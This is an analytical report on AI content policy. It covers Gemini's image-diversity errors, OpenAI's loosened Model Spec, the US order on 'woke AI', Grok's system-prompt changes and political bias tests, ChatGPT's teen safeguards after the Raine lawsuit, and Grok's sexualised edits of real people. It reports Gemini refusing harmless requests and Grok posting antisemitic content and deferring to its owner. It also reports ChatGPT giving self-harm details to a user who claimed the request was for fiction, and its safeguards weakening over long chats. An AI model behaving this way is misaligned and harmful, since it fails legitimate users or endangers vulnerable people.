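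The campaign gives the developers' position some support, because a well-funded state group made the effort to deceive a restricted model. This suggests that in 2025 Claude offered the group something that unrestricted models did not, though that advantage shrinks as open models improve.

The burden on honest users is partly unavoidable. Verification keeps spies out only if unverified users cannot get the same help, so the developer has to refuse many of their requests, even though such requests are almost always harmless. Better administration can shorten the wait for verification, but honest users will still be refused until they are verified.

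The blogger's case, however, seems to have been a false positive. Anthropic tells customers they do not need verification for everyday work such as reviewing code and patching known problems, and a one-line fix to his own product sounds like that kind of work. The company also warns approved users that its safeguards may still block some permitted work while it refines them.

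## Gemini's image generator and the dispute over political bias

People disagree about how a model should depict race or discuss abortion, so whatever rule a developer sets on such subjects, some users will consider the rule itself harmful. By contrast, most people agree that a developer should stop a spy from using its model to break into a bank's computers, even if they disagree about how many honest testers it may inconvenience by doing so.

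Google ran into this problem after adding an image generator to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024. Users were soon sharing pictures with serious historical errors. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, as well as Gemini's apparent refusal to make images of white people. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

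Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He writes that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Separately, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

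Although no law required it, Google varied the people in its pictures to try to correct a known weakness of image models, which tend to repeat the most common patterns in their training pictures. A plain request for a doctor may produce one white man after another, which also misrepresents the world.

### How hidden rewriting goes wrong

A developer can add variety by training the image model differently or by rewriting users' requests before the model receives them. Raghavan writes only that Google "tuned" the feature, which leaves open whether Gemini rewrote requests, as some users suspected.

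A chatbot can rewrite a request for a picture because it usually relies on two models. A language model turns the user's words into a fuller description, and an image model (Imagen 2, in Gemini's case) draws a picture from that description. The user sees only the picture. The added detail improves results: "a dog in a park" works better once the language model has added a breed, a season and a camera angle. But the developer can also instruct the language model to add an ethnicity or a sex whenever a request mentions people without specifying either. One request for a doctor might then become a request for a South Asian woman in a white coat, and the next a request for a Black man.

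People leave details out of image requests for different reasons. Someone who asks for a doctor may not mind what the doctor looks like, while someone who asks for a German soldier in 1943 or one of America's Founding Fathers leaves out the ethnicity because the historical context already implies it. A rule that only checks whether a request mentions ethnicity treats both the same way. The language model probably has enough historical information to tell them apart, but it has to use that information before it follows the instruction to add variety.

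Suppose such a rule picks one of five ethnic groups at random for each of four pictures, and only one group fits the historical setting. The chance that all four pictures are right is (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625, so more than 99% of such requests would produce at least one obvious mistake. The rule would cause no trouble with requests for doctors or dog walkers, so a company that tested it mainly on those could easily miss the fault.

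Hiding the changes to a prompt makes the mistakes worse. A user who asks for a Viking and gets a historically unlikely one cannot tell that the system changed the request, and cannot delete the added words. Some users will reasonably suspect that the company wants to rewrite history. If Gemini had displayed the full description beside each picture, users could have corrected it themselves.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff in a note reviewed by NPR (2024) that some of the responses were "completely unacceptable". He promised clearer product guidelines, more red-teaming and a better launch process. Meanwhile, Gemini's users could not make any pictures of people, including many kinds that had drawn no complaints. Google began to restore the feature in late August 2024 with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying subscribers and only in English. Google still did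 not allow photorealistic images of identifiable people, or any images of children.

### OpenAI loosens its rules

OpenAI's changes in early 2025 dealt mainly with needless refusals. The company's Model Spec sets out how it wants its models to behave and guides their training. OpenAI published a major revision on 12 February 2025, about three weeks after Donald Trump returned to the presidency.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) explains that the revision commits the company to "intellectual freedom", which means no idea is inherently off limits for discussion as long as the model does not cause significant harm. The model should still refuse to give detailed instructions for building a bomb, but it should answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully and without an agenda of its own. OpenAI says it made this commitment because AI tools increasingly shape public debate,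 so arbitrary limits on them also limit debate. The company had consulted about 1,000 people in pilot studies but concedes that they did not represent broad public opinion.

In late March, OpenAI applied similar thinking to pictures when it launched a new image generator in ChatGPT. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, describes a move away from blanket refusals in sensitive areas. Jang, in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, gives several examples:

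- ChatGPT had refused to make a person in a picture heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian. Jang thinks these refusals wrongly implied that such features were offensive.
- OpenAI had to decide which public figures the model could depict. It chose to allow them in general and to let anyone opt out.
- Swastikas and other hate symbols could appear in educational or cultural settings, while OpenAI worked on better ways to detect harmful uses.
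- Users under 18 kept stronger protections.

Jang argues that employees of an AI company should not decide what other people may create. She also thinks developers underestimate what users lose when a model refuses, because nobody sees the jokes and drawings they would have made. Better technical controls also gave developers less reason to ban whole subjects, because they could block a narrow set of images instead.

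The Decoder suggested another explanation, that rivals with fewer restrictions on images, such as Elon Musk's xAI, may have put pressure on OpenAI. The opt-out list moves some of the burden to the people in the pictures, who have to know it exists and ask to join it.

OpenAI returned to the subject on 15 July 2025 with *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), which promised "objectivity by default" and announced that the company was developing new tests for political bias, after feedback sessions with groups from across the political spectrum. Eight days later, Trump signed an order that made political bias an issue in government contracts.

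### The order on "woke AI"

Trump told his audience that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The first complaint in the executive order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, is about a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. The order does not name Gemini, but the description fits. It attributes the changes to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy, whereas Raghavan had described a reasonable aim that Google carried out badly.

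The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers follow two principles. It doesn't apply to what companies offer to everyone else, which it expresses reluctance to regulate. Under "truth-seeking", a model must give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers in favour of dogmas "such as DEI", and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

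Under that last exception, a company could apparently give its model a political slant and still satisfy this part of the order by publishing the system prompt that creates it. For example, an instruction to vary the ethnicity of people in pictures would break the rule if it were hidden, but might not if it were published. The truth-seeking principle would still apply to false answers.

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending, issued detailed guidance on 11 December, three weeks after the order's deadline. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the office's director, Vought (2025), tells agencies to obtain four things whenever they seek to buy a language model: the developer's usage policy, a summary document about the model or its data, instructions for users, and a way for users to report biased outputs. The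 major developers already publish most of this.

Agencies may ask for more information if they think a particular use requires it. This can include system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, the results of the vendor's own bias tests, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government, which would cover censorship like that in DeepSeek-R1. Agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights.

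A vendor that breaks the terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If it refuses, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It lapses after two years unless the office extends it.

The order's main example is an image generator, but its definition of a language model covers only systems that produce text. Vought partly fills this gap by telling agencies to apply his guidance to image tools "where practicable".

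Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to write these requirements into their purchasing policies. Two weeks later, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance on the legal site Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have to amend an existing contract only where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend it. An agency that requests only the minimum never sees a measurement of bias, so the order's early effect may be mostly on paperwork and on what companies choose to test.

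Brookings, a research institute in Washington, raises a different objection, asking whether the policy invites discrimination. The previous administration had warned that careless use of AI could reproduce existing inequalities. Trump's order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts to be kept out of models. A vendor might decide it is safer not to check whether its model treats applicants of different races alike, even though a model that treated them differently would also fail the order's own standard of accuracy.

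### Grok's instructions in July 2025

The owner of a chatbot can change its politics much faster than a government can. Musk had complained publicly about several replies from Grok, the xAI chatbot that answers users on his social network X. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, its answer was misinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his favourite concerns, the radio programme Here & Now (2025) reported.

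In June, Grok stated that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that the statement was correct. The changes that followed were all to the system prompt and came quickly, so they are easiest to follow in order, together with an earlier incident in May.

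| Date in 2025 | Change to Grok's instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | An employee adds a line about "white genocide" in South Africa without approval | Grok repeats the claim in public; xAI removes the line and publishes its prompts |
| 6 July | Grok should treat subjective views from the media as biased and "not shy away" from well-supported "politically incorrect" claims | Some answers move to the right |
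| 7 July, late evening | A code update brings back old instructions | Antisemitic posts over the next 16 hours |
| 8 July | xAI removes the line about politically incorrect claims | xAI also suspends Grok's replies |
| 11 July | Grok should not blindly trust mainstream media | More answers move to the right |
| 15 July | xAI restores an earlier prompt that allows politically incorrect claims | |

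On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked a Jewish surname to hatred of white people. Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey partly blocked access to the chatbot. The next day Musk blamed the remarks on Grok being too compliant with users, some of whom had been goading it.

xAI later apologised and gave a fuller explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. Its engineers had removed instructions one at a time to see which ones caused the posts. They blamed lines in the old code that told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. In a thread full of hatred, a chatbot that copies the tone of earlier posts will produce more hatred.

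Press reports had blamed the published change of 6 July. The timing supports xAI's account, since the worst posts came within hours of the code update. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* mentions no second outburst after xAI restored the permission to be politically incorrect on 15 July, which suggests that this line alone was not enough to cause the first. But outsiders cannot fully check xAI's explanation. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* found that one of the lines xAI blamed had never appeared in the prompts the company published.

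Grok 4, a new version that xAI released the same month, had a related fault. When asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject and agreed with them. xAI attributed this to the model's reasoning about who had made it, and added an instruction that answers must come from "independent analysis", according to Willison.

To measure the political effect of the prompt changes, The New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. The reporters changed only the prompt, so it probably caused the differences between the answers. On the question about political violence, Grok's answer under the May prompt took no side, while its answer under the 6 July prompt attributed more of the incidents to the left.

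FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on the economy and the role of government. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. The instructions therefore affected Grok's answers, but xAI could not move every answer where Musk wanted it.

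### How developers measure political bias

A test of political bias requires some idea of what an unbiased answer looks like, and OpenAI and Anthropic chose different ones. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) looks for bias in how ChatGPT treats the user and the subject. The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from angry left-wing through neutral to angry right-wing, to show how the user's own slant affects the answer.

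Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 lowered bias by about 30%. Angry left-wing questions made the models' answers less neutral than angry right-wing ones did.

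OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most of those responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If only one response in 1,000 concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 10% of political responses showed signs of bias. OpenAI does not publish the share of responses that concern politics.

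Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argues that the test doesn't match what OpenAI says about objectivity. Several of the five faults concern the model's manner, such as whether it echoes an angry user. A calm and balanced answer could avoid those faults and still get an important fact wrong.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares the answers each model gives when asked to do the same task for opposing political sides, such as writing one persuasive essay for a policy and another against it. The test used 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the model had put equal effort and evidence into both answers. A model that writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score.

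| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | xAI's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Anthropic's |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Anthropic's |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Meta's |

The comparison favours Claude somewhat, because its system prompt included new instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the results. The differences among the top four models are too small to rank them.

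Anthropic checked its grader, Claude, against other models. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's judgement on individual pairs 92% of the time, whereas human raters in a similar test agreed with one another 85% of the time. Agreement between models shows that the scores are consistent, but two models could make the same mistakes. Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on which model does the grading.

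Both companies concentrated on American politics, and Anthropic tested only single replies, not long conversations. Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy, because a model that makes equally strong cases for both sides when the evidence strongly favours one will score well but may mislead readers.

Another limit is that a model may write equally good essays for both parties when asked and still give a slanted answer to a direct question, which is what the Times had tested. Grok's 96% therefore does not contradict the Times's findings, which also came from a different version of Grok.

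Outside research adds the opinions of ordinary users, which the companies' own measures lack. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two colleagues, who asked people to judge how popular models discussed contentious topics. Republicans and Democrats both perceived a lean to the left. Many of the models could take a more neutral stance when prompted, and more users trusted them when they did. An accurate answer can look biased to someone who believes otherwise, so a perceived lean does not prove an error. But Democrats perceived it too, which makes it harder to dismiss as a partisan grievance. Pan and Xu (2026) instead checked Chinese models' answers for missing or false facts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published scores include no such check for American politics.

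### Correcting errors or pleasing the powerful

Developers can reasonably claim that they were correcting mistakes. Google's pictures were wrong by its own standard, because Raghavan wanted images of historical settings to be accurate. The company acted within days of the outcry, 17 months before Trump's order. OpenAI's refusal to make someone in a picture heavier protected nobody. xAI's removal of the instructions behind the antisemitic posts can also be explained without politics.

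The suspicion that companies yield to whoever holds power is based largely on timing. OpenAI revised its Model Spec soon after a change of president and promised objectivity eight days before the order. Anthropic published its comparison in November 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported it in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI". A company that hopes to sell to federal agencies has an obvious reason to publish a good score.

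However, timing is weak evidence here. OpenAI had published its first Model Spec in May 2024, before the election, and Anthropic had been training Claude to discuss politics even-handedly since early that year. OpenAI's image policy also made it easier to draw satirical pictures of politicians, including those in office. A company can fix a genuine fault at a time when doing so also benefits it, so political pressure may have had more effect on when the companies acted and how they described their changes than on what they changed.

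Deference to power explains the changes to Grok better, though the power was that of its owner, Elon Musk. After he objected to particular answers, new instructions moved them towards his views. On political violence, the new answer was less accurate than the one he had complained about, so the change did not correct an error.

Conservative critics were right that Gemini had a serious fault, and both the Stanford study and OpenAI's own results give some support to their wider complaint that models lean left. Critics on the left are right that the order treats one side's ideas as ideology and names no dogma from the other. They can also point out that Google was trying to solve a real problem. An image model that draws every doctor as a white man is inaccurate too, and a developer that simply removes the tuning will bring that error back.

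## ChatGPT's rules for teenagers, users in distress and adult content

OpenAI applies the same rules on political subjects to every user, but its rules on self-harm and sex increasingly depend on the user's age, which the company often has to guess. From 2025 it tightened these rules for teenagers and people in distress. It also promised to loosen them for adults, then put the most contested part of that promise on hold.

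### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. Their *Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including wrongful death, negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the same day, describes the safeguards. Since early 2023 the company had trained its models not to give self-harm instructions, to respond with sympathy and to direct people to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. Classifiers blocked replies that broke these rules, with stricter settings for minors and people who were not signed in.

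According to the parents, ChatGPT often referred Adam to crisis lines but gave him information it should have withheld when he said his questions were for a fictional character. They allege that he learned from ChatGPT's replies that a fictional purpose would make a difference. People had used fiction to get around ChatGPT's refusals since the DAN prompts of 2022, but most of those prompts came from people testing the chatbot or playing with it.

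The parents also allege that OpenAI failed to act on the danger its monitoring had detected. According to court papers cited in Orlins's *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a newsletter strongly critical of OpenAI, the company's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The parents argue in their complaint that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, as it already did when users asked for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

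The parents' *First Amended Complaint* adds that OpenAI had loosened its rules two months before Adam's death. The February 2025 revision of the Model Spec, which promised "intellectual freedom", removed self-harm from the list of subjects ChatGPT had to refuse, but still told the model not to encourage it. Orlins writes that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to a few hundred in April, and that the share about self-harm rose tenfold. The timing does not prove that the new rule caused the increase, because someone whose condition is worsening may also turn to a chatbot more often.

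### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in a post on 26 August that its safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly give a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, then give a reply that breaks its rules many messages later. OpenAI also said that its classifiers sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were and let through replies they should have blocked.

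The post does not explain why the training degrades, but both causes proposed in *Jailbroken* seem plausible. If safety training consists mostly of short exchanges, a conversation of several hundred messages is unlike anything it covered. The model has also learned to produce probable continuations of text, and a sudden refusal is a less probable continuation after weeks of intimate conversation.

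Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened, because a small chance of a harmful reply adds up over thousands of messages, just as it does over repeated jailbreak attempts. A message can also look ordinary by itself but alarming beside what the same person wrote the day before. OpenAI later gave its models "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of risk. It reports that the notes improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistaken note could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations.

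### OpenAI's defence and the state of the case

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company pointed to its terms of service, which prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* notes that OpenAI also argued that Adam was under 18 and lacked his parents' consent, and that he had disguised his intentions to get past warnings.

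According to OpenAI's filing, quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also said that Adam had described having suicidal thoughts from the age of 11 and making cries for help that people around him ignored. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's response "disturbing" and said that Adam had used ChatGPT as OpenAI had programmed it to work.

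The terms-of-service argument looks weak, because manufacturers generally have to plan for foreseeable misuse under product law, and OpenAI had written safeguards for this situation. The causation argument is more serious, since a court has to separate ChatGPT's influence from everything else in a troubled teenager's life. The chat logs that OpenAI relies on are under seal, so outsiders cannot judge whether the complaint quotes them fairly.

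San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, joined the case with 11 others and paused all 12 until a judge was assigned to them. OpenAI supported the move and Adam's father opposed it. By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), from the local news site Focal News.

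A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless, whereas a negligence claim requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The families argue that features such as its emotional warmth are design choices, and therefore possible defects.

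In an earlier case, in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let similar claims proceed against Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters. That case offers limited guidance because it settled before the court reached the merits and, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the judge left the product question open.

### How OpenAI tightened the rules

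OpenAI announced its first changes within days of the lawsuit, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, and kept adding restrictions for the next year.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Routing | Sensitive messages go to a model that reasons before it answers |
| September 2025 | Parental controls | Parents who link accounts can set quiet hours and receive alerts about signs of acute distress |
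| October 2025 | New training for the default model | ChatGPT should recognise distress more often and calm the conversation |
| January 2026 | Age prediction | Accounts that seem to belong to minors get stricter rules |
| May 2026 | Trusted Contact | An adult can name someone for OpenAI to notify in a crisis |
| August 2026 | Teen version | Users aged 13 to 17 get tighter limits on self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content |

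Routing sends a message to a model that OpenAI considers more careful, whereas a fallback sends it to a less capable one. OpenAI says that reasoning models apply its safety rules more consistently. Some adults objected after noticing that ChatGPT had replaced the model they had chosen, sometimes after a message that was merely emotional. OpenAI said that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

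OpenAI drew on more than 170 mental health experts for the October 2025 retraining. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reports 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. On a set of conversations about suicide and self-harm chosen for their difficulty, the updated model behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. The 9% failure rate therefore does not apply to ordinary use. Clinicians who rated the same response agreed only 71 to 77% of the time, which limits how precise any such score can be.

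OpenAI also estimated how many people the rules affect. In a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million of the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. Another 0.07%, or about 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups can overlap, and OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare events can change the numbers substantially. The estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since people already in crisis may go to it for help.

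### Guessing a user's age

OpenAI used to rely mostly on the age that users gave. Its age-prediction model also factors in how long the account has existed, what times of day the user is active and how they use ChatGPT over time. No single signal is conclusive. A user who asks about algebra at four in the afternoon could be a pupil or a teacher, but several signals together can make one more likely. When the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI applies the stricter rules.

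An adult whom the system wrongly classes as a minor loses access to content such as romantic role-play and graphic violence. To regain access, the adult has to send a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Sending these carries some risk. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor that handled age-related appeals.

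The best-known error rate comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI may have improved the system since, and the figure doesn't cover adults classed as minors. As a hypothetical example, if 100 of every 1,000 users were minors and the system also misclassified 5% of adults, it would put 88 minors and 45 adults under the stricter rules. About a third of the people restricted would then be adults.

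There is less evidence on deliberate evasion. A false birth date alone should not fool a system that also looks at behaviour, but a parent's history helps a teenager using the parent's account pass as an adult. A Washington Post columnist got around the parental controls within minutes because they apply to an account rather than to a child. OpenAI said when it launched the controls that they were not foolproof against someone determined to avoid them.

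Knowing a user's age does not ensure that anyone steps in. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and age prediction. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' allegation that ChatGPT knew his age and alerted no one after he asked it directly about ending his life, 23 days before his death. OpenAI sends parental alerts only to parents who have linked their accounts. Mathias's father told Focal News that the family had never worried about the technology, and parents who aren't worried have little reason to link accounts.

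### The promise of erotica for adults

On 14 October 2025, seven weeks after the Raine lawsuit, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He wrote that OpenAI had made the chatbot restrictive out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said the company had now mitigated the serious risks and could relax most of the restrictions under a principle of treating adults like adults. The next day, after criticism, he said that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age ratings for films.

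Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, replied in The New York Times that the company should publish evidence that it had dealt with the mental health risks. His objection was reasonable because OpenAI did not publish its estimates of users in crisis until later that month. Those estimates showed how common signs of crisis were at one time, but not whether harm had fallen.

Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, reports that Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, also spoke out against the plan. OpenAI later fired her, citing an accusation of sex discrimination that she denies, and said the firing was unrelated to her opposition. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's advisers on well-being also objected, warning of emotional dependence and of minors getting access. Investors were worried too, partly because of the scandal over sexual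 images made with Grok.

The dispute over access is largely about age checks. If age prediction alone unlocked erotica, a 12% error rate would give access to about one minor in eight. Asking every interested adult for an ID would keep out more minors, but OpenAI or its contractor would then handle proof of identity for people who wanted sexual conversations. Some adults would reasonably prefer to go without erotica rather than provide ID.

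OpenAI missed its December date and then aimed for the first quarter of 2026. In March it put the feature on hold indefinitely, saying it wanted to concentrate on other products. It had closed its video app Sora less than a week earlier for the same reason. Republic World's *What Is ChatGPT’s ‘Erotic Mode’* notes that the company had not ruled out returning to the idea. In September the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. Adults had therefore accepted age prediction, and in some cases identity checks, without getting the main freedom Altman had offered alongside them.

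### Character.AI and California's law

Character.AI took a blunter approach in October 2025 when, facing lawsuits from several families, it announced that it would remove open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day, then removed the feature but still let them make stories and videos with its characters.

Such a rule is easier to apply than OpenAI's, because the company does not have to recognise a crisis during a conversation. It still has to identify minors, which Character.AI does with its own age model and outside checks. The rule also shuts out every teenager who used the chat harmlessly, including some who had become attached to a character and lost it within a month. Character.AI said minors made up less than a tenth of its users. OpenAI would lose more by doing the same, since many teenagers use ChatGPT for homework.

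California passed its companion-chatbot law, SB 243, that same month, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT probably falls within the definition, though it is not marketed as a companion. The law requires operators to:

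- tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are not talking to a person;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct;
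- report their crisis referrals to the state every year from July 2027.

People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law does not require companies to verify ages, tell parents about a crisis or end a dangerous conversation. The duties towards minors depend on what a company knows, so a company that never estimates users' ages may have fewer duties than one that does.

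Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companion chatbots for minors unless the operator could show the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared the bill would in effect ban teenagers from using such tools at all.

### Safety, privacy and adult choice

Altman had set out the conflict in a September 2025 essay on teen safety, freedom and privacy. He put safety first for teenagers. ChatGPT should not discuss suicide with them, even in fiction. If a minor had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, or the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. An adult writing a story depicting a suicide should still get help with it. Writing fiction, the purpose that allegedly got past the safeguards in Adam Raine's case, therefore remains a legitimate reason for adults to ask for such help, so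 the rule depends heavily on the user's age.

Mathias Habib's mother makes the most direct case for intervention. She said she was asleep in the same house and ChatGPT "had twenty-three days to warn a mother". But each alert requires someone to monitor private conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The following year two users filed a proposed class action, saying the company had misled them about how private their chats were. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes their complaint that outside contractors read conversations without consent. Teenagers who expect a parent to be told what they say may also stop confiding in the chatbot and not confide in anyone else.

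Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states accuse the company of making false claims about safety and of failing to check properly whether users are children. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI could answer the complaints about age checks and data collection only with an age check that needs very little data, but its present method depends on records of how people behave.

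In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, the technology writer Elgan (2026) argues that by releasing a teen version, OpenAI admits that it knows how to make ChatGPT less harmful and chooses not to do so for adults. The teen version, for example, must not suggest that it has feelings for the user. His conclusion goes too far, since a limit that suits a 14-year-old can be insulting to a 40-year-old novelist. But he is right that age is a poor proxy for vulnerability. Two of the men whose families are suing OpenAI, Zane Shamblin and Joshua Enneking, were 23 and 26 when they died, so rules for teenagers would not have covered them. OpenAI now offers adults Trusted Contact, an optional feature that can notify someone they have chosen. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that both automated systems and trained reviewers look for signs of risk before the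 company notifies anyone. The feature helps only adults who have named a contact before a crisis.

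## Grok and sexualised images of real people

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X had Grok, xAI's chatbot, undress women and children in ordinary photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Grok's image editor mostly endangered people other than its users, whereas OpenAI wrote its rules on self-harm and sex to protect the person using ChatGPT. Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, which is now called SpaceXAI.

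Grok had been able to make images since August 2024. On X, a user could supply a photograph, ask for a change in a few words and get the edited picture as a public reply. In May 2025 the technology site 404 Media reported that Grok would replace women's clothes with bikinis or lingerie when asked. Grok still complied with such requests in late December, when they became a trend. Some users asked for sexual poses, and others had Grok add blood and bruises.

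On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates the surge in requests from that day. Musk's post probably publicised the trend but cannot have started it, since users were already making such edits the week before.

### Estimates of scale

Only the company has a full record of what Grok produced, so outsiders had to estimate the scale from samples.

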